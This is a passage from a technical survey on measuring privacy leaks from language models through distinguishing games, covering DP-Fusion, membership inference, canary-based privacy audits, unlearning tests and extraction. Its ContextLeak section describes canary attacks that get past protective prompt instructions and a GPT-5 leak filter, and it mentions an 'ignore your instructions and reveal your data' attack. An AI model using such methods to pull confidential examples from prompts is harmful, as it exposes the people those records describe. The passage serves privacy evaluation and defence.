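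Suppose there is only one group and the next token determines the greeting. The probability of a formal greeting is 50% with the redacted profile and 60% with the full one. The divergence between the two is about 0.04. If the limit is 0.01, λ is about 0.5 and the mixture gives a formal greeting 55% of the time.

The same limit has a much stronger effect on a token that would reveal the secret. If the next token is the patient's first name, the model might give it a probability of 95% with the full document and 0.1% with the redacted one. With a limit of 0.01, the mixture can raise that 0.1% only to about 0.4%.

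### What the experiment and the proof establish

Thareja and colleagues tested DP-Fusion with a token-recovery game. The challenger picks one group of tokens, such as the names in a document, and gives the adversary the rewritten text, the original document without that group, and five candidates for the missing tokens. The adversary also knows the method and has the model's weights. It wins if it picks the right candidate, and random guessing would win 20% of the time.

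The documents were European Court of Human Rights rulings in which people had marked eight types of private information. The model was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. The table shows the success rate of the best of five attacks and the perplexity, which measures how poorly the system's probabilities predict the original document. A perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1.

| Method | Adversary's success rate | Perplexity |
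|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewrite of the full document | 62.7% | 1.03 |
| Ordinary rewrite of the redacted document | 29.0% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, divergence limit 0.01 | 27.3% | 1.459 |
| DP-Fusion, divergence limit 0.10 | 29.3% | 1.426 |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier method | 28.7% | 8.44 |
| DP-Decoding, an earlier method | 20.3% | 14.15 |

The ordinary rewrite of the full document leaked badly, even though the instructions asked the model to protect privacy. A success rate of 62.7% with five candidates is an advantage of 0.53 by the general formula. The two earlier methods, DP-Prompt and DP-Decoding, leaked much less but badly damaged the text. DP-Prompt restricts the range of the model's scores and samples at a high temperature, and DP-Decoding mixes the model's probabilities with equal probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

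The adversary also beat 20% on the rewrite of the redacted document, which the model wrote without seeing the sensitive tokens. Some candidates probably fit the rest of the document better than others, and Thareja and colleagues note that when the sensitive tokens are related to the surrounding text, the baseline has to be measured. So a fairer baseline here is about 29%. Every success rate is a multiple of 1/300, which suggests 300 games per method and an uncertainty of about five percentage points. The experiment therefore found no clear leak from DP-Fusion beyond what the adversary could infer from the redacted document.

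However, DP-Fusion improved little on redaction. At the looser limit, it closed about 8% of the gap in perplexity between the redacted and full documents. GPT-4o-mini judged that DP-Fusion's rewrite kept more of the original information than the redacted version 56% of the time at the looser limit and 45% at the stricter one. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more sensitive tokens, because redaction removes more from them.

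The proof is much weaker than the experiment suggests. For T tokens, m groups and a divergence limit of 2β, the theorem gives each group

ε = T · log((m − 1)/m + e^(4β)/m) + log(1/δ)

For texts of up to 900 tokens, the average ε ranged from 16 to 66 across the settings tested. Even at 16, the permitted advantage is within one millionth of 1. It would stay close to 1 for shorter texts, because Thareja and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which makes the last term of ε 6.9, and that term alone allows an advantage of 0.998. The evidence that DP-Fusion protects these documents therefore comes from the failure of particular attacks, and a better adversary might succeed.

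DP-Fusion also needs more computing power. Ordinary generation runs the model once per token. DP-Fusion runs it once for the redacted document and once for each group, which makes nine passes per token for a document with all eight types of private information. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay is about the same as for one pass, but the total computation is about nine times as great. Treating all the sensitive tokens as one group reduces this to two passes but makes ε larger.

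As with Prϵϵmpt, the guarantee covers only labelled tokens. Human labels mostly avoided this problem in the experiment, but an off-the-shelf labelling program missed 3.9% of the sensitive tokens in the same documents. The proof also assumes that one group reveals nothing about another. If the bankruptcy in the email assistant's profile is labelled but a note about a debt counsellor is not, the replies can still reveal the bankruptcy through the note.

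Humphries and colleagues describe the general problem for training data, where differential privacy limits the effect of one item but other items may contain much of the same information. If one fact about a user affects ten protected lines of a profile, the relevant limit is the one for 10ε.

### Estimating ε from an adversary's errors

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and playing the game can give a lower one. Rearranging the two inequalities for the true and false positive rates shows that ε must be at least as large as both of these:

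log((TPR − δ) / FPR) and log((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR))

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues work through an example with 200 games, 100 for each value of the hidden bit. The adversary gets 65 true positives and 25 false positives. If these rates were exact and δ were negligible, the two lower bounds on ε would be log(0.65/0.25) = 0.96 and log(0.75/0.35) = 0.76, so ε would be at least 0.96. From the advantage of 0.40 alone, we could conclude only that ε is at least 0.85, so reporting both rates is worthwhile.

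The error rates are only estimates, however. Combining a separate interval for each rate gives a 90% interval of 0.30 to 1.49 for ε. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues narrow this to 0.52 to 1.27 by treating the two rates jointly. As with the advantage, only the lower end applies to the system as a whole, but it can expose a false claim. If a developer had promised an ε of 0.1, this result would be evidence of a mistake in the proof or the software.

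The number of games limits how large an ε an experimenter can demonstrate. If an adversary is right in all of 2,000 games, the lower bound on ε is 5.6 to 6.25 with 90% confidence, depending on the statistical method. A perfect score in 100 games gives a lower bound of only 2.6 with 95% confidence, by the exact binomial method. Raising the bound by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many games, so confirming that a system's ε is as high as 16 would take tens of millions of games without an error.

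### ContextLeak

In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this method to test defences for in-context learning, in which an operator puts worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. A hospital might include past patients' symptoms and diagnoses so that the model can assess a new patient. The defences are meant to stop users from learning about any individual example.

In each game, the challenger tossed a coin to decide whether to replace one of the examples with a canary. The adversary knew the canary's text and sent a question designed to make the answer depend on whether the canary was there. Choi and colleagues tried random strings of characters, sequences of rare word fragments and obviously false statements as canaries. Random strings generally worked well. An automated tool then refined the questions.

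Choi and colleagues tested three defences that offer no mathematical guarantee. Two were protective instructions modelled on winning entries in a competition, and the third used GPT-5 to block answers that leaked private information. On a task with two possible labels, the GPT-5 filter stopped an ordinary attack that told the model to ignore its instructions and reveal its data. But the canary adversary achieved what they call "full leakage" against all three defences, with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1.

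The filter failed because the answer didn't have to contain any private text. If the model gives one label when the canary is present and the other when it is absent, the adversary can infer the hidden bit from an answer that looks normal. The test is deliberately severe, since the adversary already knows the exact text of the canary. It shows that a user who has a copy of a record could confirm that it is in the prompt, but it doesn't show that a stranger could extract the record.

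Choi and colleagues also tested two differentially private defences. In both, the software divides 20 examples into ten pairs and runs the model once with each pair, so a canary can affect only one of the ten answers. The methods then combine the answers differently:

- **Report-noisy-max** is for tasks with a fixed list of labels. It counts the votes for each label, adds random noise to the counts and returns the label with the highest total.
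- **Embedding-space aggregation** is for free text. It averages numerical summaries of the ten answers, adds noise, and returns whichever of several candidate answers is closest to the result. The model writes these candidates without seeing the private examples.

As expected, the adversary did better as the theoretical ε increased. It saw the noisy totals or averages directly, so it had more information than an ordinary user, who gets only the final answer. Choi and colleagues also chose the adversary's threshold to maximise accuracy at each ε. If they chose it using the same games they scored, this would have inflated the weaker results.

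At high values of ε, the leak they measured levelled off well below the theoretical limit. When they put all the examples in one group instead of ten, the gap disappeared. Dividing the examples into groups therefore seems to provide some protection of its own, which the proofs don't account for.

Both private methods made the answers worse, even without noise. With report-noisy-max, each run of the model receives two examples instead of 20. With embedding-space aggregation, the final answer is always one that the model generated without the private examples, and its quality barely improved as ε increased. Choi and colleagues conclude that existing defences either leak completely or severely reduce performance.

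### Newer methods

Private PoEtry shows that the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. A vote records only the model's first choice, so a narrow preference counts as much as near certainty. Romijnders and colleagues instead run the model once per example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each possible answer. They replace values below a fixed minimum with that minimum, which limits the influence of any single example. They then draw an answer at random, favouring answers with high totals. A smaller ε makes the answers' chances more equal.

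The table shows accuracy on three classification tasks with eight examples and Qwen3-4B. Both private methods have an ε of 4.

| Method | News topics | Encyclopedia entries | Types of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Report-noisy-max | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Private PoEtry | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Eight examples, no privacy | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |

With so few examples, report-noisy-max was less accurate on two of the tasks than using no examples, which also gives perfect privacy. It did much better with 25 examples, coming within about two percentage points of Private PoEtry on every task.

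Romijnders and colleagues also tested whether an adversary could tell which examples were in the prompt. Across four tasks, the adversary's AUC was between 56.9% and 93.9% without protection and between 49.8% and 53.8% with it, where 50% is chance. However, they ran this test at ε = 1, which limits the advantage to 0.46, while the accuracy figures in the table are for ε = 4, which allows an advantage of up to 0.96. That ε of 4 covers only one answer, so answering a second question about the same examples would bring the total to 8 under the simple rule.

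Longer texts are harder to generate privately because every token uses up some of the privacy budget. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) generates long texts from a batch of confidential documents, using the randomness of ordinary sampling to guarantee privacy. The model scores each possible next token once for every document, and the software averages the scores before drawing a token. If changing one document can move any average score by at most Δ, then drawing at temperature τ satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 2Δ/τ per token.

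Earlier methods kept Δ small by limiting the scores. But most of a score reflects general knowledge, such as grammar, which the model would have without the documents. InvisibleInk also calculates scores without any document and limits only the difference that each document makes. These differences vary about a tenth as much as the full scores, so a limit of about 1 is enough where earlier methods needed about 8. With a limit of 1, eight documents and a temperature of 1, Δ is 1/8 and ε is at most 0.25 per token.

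Vinod and colleagues report that this reduces the computation needed for a given quality and level of privacy by a factor of 8 to 16. Generating private text now takes less than four to eight times as much computation as generating ordinary text, whereas the leading earlier method took at least 100 times as much. However, the method needs a batch. An email assistant with a single profile has nothing to average it with, and the same calculation for one document gives an ε of 2 for every token.

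*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) protects very long documents from a different adversary, the company that runs the model. The user's computer adds noise to each token's numerical representation and replaces the token with the one closest to the result, which often has a similar meaning. The model then reads the altered text in sections, taking notes. With documents of 1.8 million tokens, 39% of answers contained the correct phrase at ε = 6, 59% at ε = 7 and 63% at ε = 8. The best alternative at that length scored 0%, 18% and 23%.

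These values of ε are not comparable with the others in this section because, as with the noisy numbers in Prϵϵmpt, the guarantee depends on how far apart two inputs are. An ε of 7 makes a word much harder to tell from a close synonym than from an unrelated word. DP-MIND also restores the original words in the finished answer, so, like Prϵϵmpt, it doesn't protect them from other readers of that answer.

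## The game played over training data

A hidden input can also reach a model through its training. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a particular infection. Anyone who can tell that a neighbor's record was in the training set knows that the neighbor had the infection, even if the model never outputs a word of it. To test for this kind of leak, the challenger can use the hidden bit to decide which records go into training. Alternatively, the challenger can use the bit to decide whether to show the adversary a record from the training set or a new one.

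### The membership game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* gives the standard version of the game. The game requires a training method, a number of records n, and a distribution **D** that the records come from.

1. The challenger draws n records from **D** to form the training set S, and trains a model on S.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get the hidden bit b.
3. If b is 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b is 1, it draws a new record z from **D**.
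4. The adversary receives z and access to the model. It also knows n and **D**.
5. The adversary announces a guess, b′, and wins if b′ = b.

When calculating the advantage, a "positive" is a record that the adversary takes to be from the training set.

A simple adversary answers "training record" whenever the model classifies z correctly. Its true positive rate is the model's accuracy on training records, and its false positive rate is the model's accuracy on new ones. If the model gets 99% of training records and 84% of new records right, the advantage is the difference, 0.15. This gap is a standard measure of overfitting, so a model that overfits always leaks something about membership. The converse is false, as the paper shows with a malicious training method whose models overfit hardly more than normal ones but still reveal through their answers which records they trained on.

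In step 3, the new record comes from the whole of **D**, so it may match a record in S. Salem and colleagues show that excluding such matches can let an adversary win without the model. Suppose half of all records are identical blank forms. A large training set almost certainly contains a blank form, which would rule out blank forms as the new record. An adversary that answers "training record" for every blank form would then have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate close to zero. Under the original rule, a blank form is equally likely for either value of b, so this strategy gives the adversary no advantage.

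### Five games about training data

Researchers have defined many variants of this game, often with small differences that change what the result means. Salem and colleagues sorted them into five basic games by what the adversary wants to find out.

| Game | What the adversary tries to find out | What it knows besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Whether a record was in the training set | The whole record |
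| Attribute | A missing field of a training record, such as a diagnosis | The rest of the record |
| Property | Which of two populations the training data came from | What both populations look like |
| Reconstruction | The one training record it doesn't know | All the other training records |
| Differential privacy | Which of two records was in the training set | Both records and all the others, which it chose itself |

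In the attribute game, the adversary's advantage is its success rate on training records minus its success rate on records not used in training. A medical model can help someone guess any patient's diagnosis, even if that patient's record was not in the training data. Subtracting the second rate removes the effect of this general knowledge and leaves only what the model reveals about its training set.

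Salem and colleagues used reductions to work out when security in one game implies security in another. For example, an adversary that wins the attribute game can be turned into one that wins the membership game. The membership adversary has the whole record. It hides the diagnosis, gives the rest to the attribute adversary, and answers "training record" if the attribute adversary guesses the diagnosis correctly. If the attribute adversary is right for 70% of training records and 55% of other records, the membership adversary's true and false positive rates are 70% and 55%, so both adversaries have an advantage of 0.15. A model that limits every membership adversary to an advantage of 0.05 therefore limits every attribute adversary to 0.05 as well.

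The reverse reduction gives a much weaker bound. The attribute adversary picks one of the m possible diagnoses at random and uses a membership adversary to test whether the completed record was in the training set, which divides the advantage by m. With 20 possible diagnoses, a limit of 0.05 in the attribute game guarantees only that the membership advantage is at most 1, which is always true. Security against reconstruction also implies security against membership inference in theory, but the loss factor is the number of possible records, which is so large for text that the implication has no practical value.

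An adversary in the differential privacy game can imitate a membership adversary by choosing all its records at random, so any limit on advantage in that game also applies in the membership and attribute games. A weaker limit applies to reconstruction, under some conditions on how varied the possible records are. Differentially private training therefore protects against all three attacks. Security in the property game neither implies nor follows from security in any of the other games.

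### One example that separates the games

A toy example from the proofs by Salem and colleagues shows why a low membership advantage can mislead. Each record is a random bit, and "training" adds up the bits and publishes the total.

With 10,000 records, the total typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so the effect of a single record is hard to detect. Salem and colleagues prove that the membership advantage is at most 1/√n, which is 0.01 here. But the total protects a record only from people who don't know the others, and the adversary in the differential privacy game chose the other 9,999 bits. It can subtract their sum from the published total to get the last bit, which gives it an advantage of 1. The same subtraction wins the reconstruction game.

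Adding random noise with an average size of 10 defeats the subtraction and makes the total differentially private with ε = 0.1, but it doesn't protect the property of the population. If each bit is 1 with probability 50% in one population and 60% in another, the total will be close to 5,000 or 6,000, and noise of 10 can't hide a difference of 1,000. A hospital that trained its model with differential privacy could still reveal what share of its patients smoke.

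### Why a faithful game takes many models

Each round of the membership game requires a full training run, because it uses a new training set. A round of the game played over prompts requires only a few responses. In both games, measuring an advantage to within 0.1 takes 384 rounds.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to avoid this. A privacy audit is an experiment that puts a lower bound on ε, and audits had typically needed hundreds of training runs. Their method tosses many coins for the same run:

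1. The auditor prepares m canaries, which are artificial records made to be easy to detect.
2. For each canary, the auditor tosses a separate fair coin to decide whether to include it in the training data.
3. The auditor trains one model on the included canaries and the ordinary data.
4. The adversary gives each canary a score, such as how well the model predicts it.
5. The adversary guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. It can skip those in the middle.

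Other researchers had already tested many records on one model, but had not proved that this was valid. The guesses all depend on the same model, so they aren't independent, as the usual formulas assume. Steinke and colleagues proved that this dependence matters little. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private and δ is negligible, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads in the same number of tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

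For example, suppose the adversary makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. If ε were 1, on average at most 73% of the guesses would be right, and getting 800 or more right would be extremely unlikely. The result rules out values of ε below about 1.25 at the 95% level, so the auditor can report that ε is at least 1.25.

The method showed that ε was at least 1.8 for an image classifier with a proven upper bound of 4. The auditor could see the model's weights at every step of training, which is more access than most adversaries have. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

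The gap between 1.8 and 4 doesn't show that the true ε is lower than the proof allows. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the one-run method can't reach the true value for some common kinds of noise, however carefully the auditor sets it up. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a variant that inserts one canary from each of several sets, which gives tighter estimates when the auditor can see the weights. Any training method will look private if the model barely learns from the canaries.

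### Canaries for language models

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that tests using random tokens have misled model developers. Developers insert sequences of these tokens into the training data, find that their models memorize few of them, and report little memorization. Researchers who look for the training text that is easiest to extract from the same kinds of models do find some.

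Panda and colleagues built better canaries by adding a single secret token to the end of an ordinary piece of text. They chose a token that rarely appears in the training data, or one to which the model gave a very low probability at that point, rather than a random token. A model has to change more to learn an unlikely token, which makes the canary's inclusion easier to detect. They used 1,000 canaries in a dataset of 36 million tokens, and a simple adversary that answers "included" if the model predicts the canary well enough.

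With a Qwen2.5 model of half a billion weights, this adversary detected 49.6% of the included canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for the earlier type of canary. At that threshold the advantage rises from 0.03 to 0.49, although neither the model nor the method of guessing improved. For differentially private training with a proven ε of 4, the new canaries gave a lower bound of about 1 on ε. Panda and colleagues describe this as the first informative audit of a language model by an adversary that can't train comparison models or watch the training.

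Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, let a language model write the canaries. They asked it for emails at a high temperature, which produced strange but mostly language-like text, and then fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, on emails from the energy company Enron. They included 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000 from the same source. The adversary scored each canary by

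score = log(probability under the fine-tuned model) − log(probability under the original model)

The second term corrects for text that would be likely under any model. The original model is therefore a ready-made comparison model, which an auditor of a model trained from scratch would not have.

Canaries generated at a temperature of 3, which makes text very random, were the best for membership inference. Sequences of purely random tokens were worse unless each appeared 30 times in the training data. Less random canaries, generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5, were the best for testing whether an adversary given the first 50 tokens of a canary could recover the next ten. Most of these results come from canaries that appeared ten times each and made up 6.4% of the training data, and text that appears only once would leave a weaker trace.

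Mitchell and colleagues also tested an adversary with access only to 100,000 emails generated by the fine-tuned model. Companies sometimes release such synthetic text, believing it is safe to share. The adversary fine-tuned its own copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails and used that copy to compute the same scores. It could still detect canaries and recover parts of some, though it did much worse than an adversary with access to the fine-tuned model.

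Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) had found that synthetic text leaks membership, but that canaries designed for testing a model work less well on synthetic text because very unusual records hardly affect what the model writes. The newer results agree for random tokens, which were the weakest canaries in this test. But the canaries generated at a temperature of 3 look almost as random and were the strongest for membership inference. A canary seems to work better if a language model could plausibly have written it.

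All these methods require the auditor to insert canaries before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using random strings that were already in the data. Suppose a web page in the training set contains a 32-character random code. The auditor can generate thousands of new codes in the same format and check whether the model assigns the real one a higher probability than the others. This works on a finished model because the original code was already generated at random, so the auditor doesn't have to insert one.

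### What the strongest membership tests found

Canaries show how much a model can reveal about unusual records. To measure the risk for ordinary text, Hayes and colleagues used their stronger adversary, LiRA, which compares the target model with many reference models. They trained each reference model on a random half of a pool of web texts, so any given text was in the training data of about half the reference models.

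The table shows the results with 128 reference models per attack. Each model was trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for efficient training. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

| Weights in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
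| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a best advantage of about 0.29, and an AUC of 0.553 to about 0.08. The leak is modest and doesn't grow steadily with model size, but in this experiment larger models also had more training data. When Hayes and colleagues gave every model the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more.

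Repetition made a bigger difference. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over its training set and 0.744 after two passes over half as much text. For the model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts used late in training were also easier to identify, and the most exposed texts tended to be long.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular document. For many texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and it varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random choices. Even the adversary's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the training set of the 140-million-weight model, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Someone who relied on these answers to accuse a developer of using a document would be wrong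 29% of the time.

The largest of these models has about a billion weights, and nobody is likely to train 128 copies of a leading commercial model to repeat the test. Methods that need less computation use only the finished model. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes one called CAMIA, which combines several signals and can evaluate 1,000 texts in about 38 minutes on one processor. On scientific papers and Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, it raised the true positive rate from 20.11% to 32.00% at a false positive rate of 1%. The meaning of such a figure depends on where the non-members came from, because members and non-members can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model.

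### Comparing old text with new text

Researchers who study a finished model can't toss a coin to decide which texts it was trained on. They need texts they know weren't in its training data, and the easiest to find are those written after that data was collected. Many tests have therefore used older texts as members and newer texts as non-members.

In such a test, the hidden bit depends on when the text was written. Suppose a model's training data ends in 2023. If 30% of the newer texts and none of the older ones mention a later event, an adversary that looks only for such mentions has an advantage of 0.30 without querying the model. Looking for new names, products and topics as well would increase its advantage further.

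Hayes and colleagues list several methods that reported an AUC of about 0.8 on data of this kind. Those scores should have looked suspicious, because the methods used no reference models yet scored higher than attacks using 128 reference models did on any model trained on its data only once.

Several studies exposed the problem in 2024. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr reported that "blind" adversaries, which never see the model, outperformed attacks that use it. Duan and colleagues tested a range of methods on language models and found them largely ineffective, partly, they argued, because these models are typically trained on their data only once. According to Panda and colleagues, related studies confirmed that the earlier attacks had succeeded mainly because the two sets of texts differed.

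A theorem by Salem and colleagues helps explain how this happens. It covers a game in which members and non-members come from two different sources, and the adversary doesn't know which source supplied the training data. The adversary's advantage is at most the best advantage in an ordinary membership game within one source plus the best advantage in a property game about which source the model trained on. A high score can therefore come entirely from identifying the source. Comparing old text with new text is even easier for the adversary, because it already knows that the training data came from the older source.

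An experimenter can check for this flaw by also running a blind adversary. If the blind adversary does as well as the one that uses the model, the test provides no evidence of a leak. It is better to make the bit random, either by splitting the data at random before training, as Hayes and colleagues did, or by using canaries or random strings already in the data.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

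Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. If a developer has already trained a model on that data, they can retrain it from scratch without the data, but this is expensive. Machine unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model.

The membership game can test whether a model has unlearned part of its training data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes a version in which the challenger trains a model and then makes it unlearn some of the training records. The challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to show the adversary an unlearned record or one that was never in the training set. If the adversary can't tell which it was shown, the unlearning has worked, at least against that adversary.

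A single run of this test can give a misleading result even for perfect unlearning. Suppose the records are photographs, and 30% of those to be forgotten are blurry, compared with 20% of those in the comparison set. An adversary that answers "forgotten" for every blurry photograph has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%. Its advantage appears to be 0.10 even if the developer retrained the model from scratch without either set.

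Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, designed a game that corrects for this. The challenger randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two the same size. It trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The adversary sees records from either the forget set or the test set and guesses which. Its advantage is averaged over every possible split, so each record is in the forget set as often as in the test set. Any bias towards particular records therefore cancels out, and Tu and colleagues proved that every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero against full retraining.

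Nobody can run the game for every possible division, but two divisions are enough to preserve this property. The experimenter runs the game once, then swaps the forget set and the test set and runs it again. With the blurry photographs, the two results for a retrained model are 0.10 and −0.10, which average to zero. The second division has to be a swap because, with two unrelated random divisions, some adversary can, under mild conditions, have an advantage of 1 against every unlearning method, including full retraining. That adversary can win by recognizing the records without using the model.

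Tu and colleagues tested unlearning methods on image classifiers and scored each one as one minus the best adversary's advantage. Full retraining scored close to 1, as it should. But a model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.587, so even the best adversary had an advantage of only 0.413. They attribute this partly to weak adversaries, which judged one record at a time. An unlearning method could also score high because the adversaries were weak.

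They also proved an upper limit on the advantage for methods that satisfy certified removal, a formal guarantee that the unlearned model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one, with parameters ε and δ as in differential privacy. When δ is zero, the limit is 2(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, once ε is above about 1.1, so the limit is only informative for smaller values. Their experiments used values of 50 and higher, so they don't test the limit, although the scores did improve as ε fell.

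The choice of records also affects the result, as it does for canaries. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that nearly all evaluations test unlearning on randomly chosen records, regardless of how strongly the model memorized them. If the model barely learned from most of them, an unlearning method can look successful without doing much. A stricter test would use records that an adversary could easily identify before unlearning.

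Unlearning can also affect the privacy of people who didn't ask for their data to be deleted. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the game to three equally likely cases, in which the record is still in the training data, has been unlearned, or was never there. Blind guessing now succeeds a third of the time, so by the general formula, an adversary that is right half the time has an advantage of 0.25.

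## Harms that the advantage does not measure

A low advantage in the membership game shows that an adversary can't tell whether a record was in the training data. Many people worry instead that the model will output the record. Researchers often assume that preventing membership inference also prevents this. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), for example, recommends membership inference as a measure of privacy risk on the grounds that a model that resists it also resists stronger attacks, such as reconstructing the data.

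Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, argue that the distinguishing advantage does not measure the risk of extraction. They compare p₀, the probability that a model would output a given text without having trained on it, with p₁, the probability after training on it. Distinguishing depends on how far p₁ exceeds p₀, whereas extraction depends only on p₁.

Suppose the lyrics of a hit song appear on thousands of web pages, and the hidden bit determines whether one more copy goes into the training data. Given the first line, the model recites the rest 98.0% of the time with the extra copy and 97.9% of the time without it. An adversary that checks whether the model recites the song has an advantage of only 0.001, but anyone who wants the lyrics can get them from the model. Differentially private training would permit this recitation, because the model can learn the song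 from the other copies.

The advantage can also be high when nobody can extract long passages of the training data. Suppose a company trains a model on its customer service chats, and the hidden bit decides whether to include the chats from its London office. The model writes "colour" if those chats are included and "color" otherwise. The company also blocks any output that matches ten consecutive tokens of the training data. An adversary can then guess the bit from one word but cannot extract a ten-token passage.

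### A proof that compares two limits

Liu and colleagues state in two theorems that neither security in the differential privacy game nor security against extraction implies the other.

The proof uses two formulas. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits the adversary's advantage to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For extraction, the proof takes a limit from Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, who derived it for adversaries that try to reconstruct a record:

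p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

At ε = 1, the limit on the advantage is 0.46. The limit on extraction is 0.73 for a text with p₀ = 0.5, but only 0.0027 for a text with p₀ = 0.001. The limit on extraction is the higher of the two whenever

p₀ > (e^ε − 1) / (3e^ε − 1)

The right side approaches one third as ε grows, so a text with p₀ above one third meets this condition at every ε. A less likely text meets it only if ε is below ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − 3p₀)]. The paper wrongly states that this value is always less than 1.94; it is about 4.2 for p₀ = 0.33. Liu and colleagues offer the cases that meet the condition as proof of the first theorem and the other cases as proof of the second.

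This argument doesn't prove either theorem, because both formulas are upper limits, and a quantity with a higher upper limit isn't necessarily larger.

Both theorems are true, though, and examples like the song and the London office are enough to prove them. A simpler example for the first theorem is a training method that ignores the protected record. Its ε is 0, so the advantage is zero, but the model still outputs the text with probability p₀, which can be any value above zero. The threshold of one third therefore comes from comparing the two formulas and doesn't mark the point where extraction becomes dangerous. A text with p₀ = 0.2 is below the threshold, but the model would output it in one attempt out of five.

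The limit from Swanberg and colleagues, roughly e^ε times p₀ for an unlikely text, is more useful on its own. At ε = 10, differential privacy allows an advantage of up to 0.9999 in the guessing game, which is almost no protection. But an adversary trying to extract a random nine-digit number, which has a p₀ of one in a billion, would succeed at most about once in 45,000 attempts.

Swanberg and colleagues also calculated how small ε must be to keep the adversary's advantage in extraction at or below 0.05, using the general formula that subtracts the success rate of blind guessing. The largest ε that meets this limit is 17.8 for random nine-digit numbers, 2.37 for the most predictable names in a collection of emails, and 0.25 for the most popular nine-digit password. The value for the password is so low because many people choose 123456789. A test that uses only random numbers as canaries would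 greatly underestimate the risk to common secrets.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the Enron emails and estimated p₀ and p₁ for short fragments. They found some fragments that the model was likely to output even though training had hardly raised their probability, and others that it would still rarely output even though training had made them far more likely.

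They also checked whether four common membership scores predict which texts are easy to extract. The two scores that measure how well the model predicts a text tracked extraction fairly closely, while the two that correct for how predictable the text is in general tracked it less well. The score that compares the model with a reference model was the best at identifying training texts and the worst at predicting extraction. We would expect this from the distinction between p₀ and p₁, because the correction that improves a membership test also removes the part of the probability that comes from p₀.

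Differentially private training made the emails harder to extract, but lowering ε helped only modestly more, especially for passages of ten tokens. Liu and colleagues see this as support for their first theorem. Short passages include many stock phrases, and even an ε of 0 would leave the probability of such a phrase at p₀.

It is debatable whether outputting a stock phrase should count as extraction. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes passages that a model completed word for word after researchers had filtered them out of its training data. These included the alphabet and a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a match with the training data proves nothing until the researcher has run the same test on similar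 text from outside that data.

Given the first 50 tokens of passages from Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data and for 1.84% of newer passages. About a quarter of the apparent extractions can therefore be explained without memorization. When the model had to reproduce the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

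Cooper and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first to get a "calibrated memorization rate". This is an advantage, because it is a true positive rate minus a false positive rate. It also compares old text with new text, a familiar weakness that could exaggerate the difference.

The same paper shows how much detection and extraction can differ in a pretrained model. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would continue *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, in overlapping stretches of 50 tokens. They did the same for a novel that Dan Brown published after the model's training data ended. They counted a stretch of the older book as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any stretch in the newer book, excluding the newer book's quotations from older sources.

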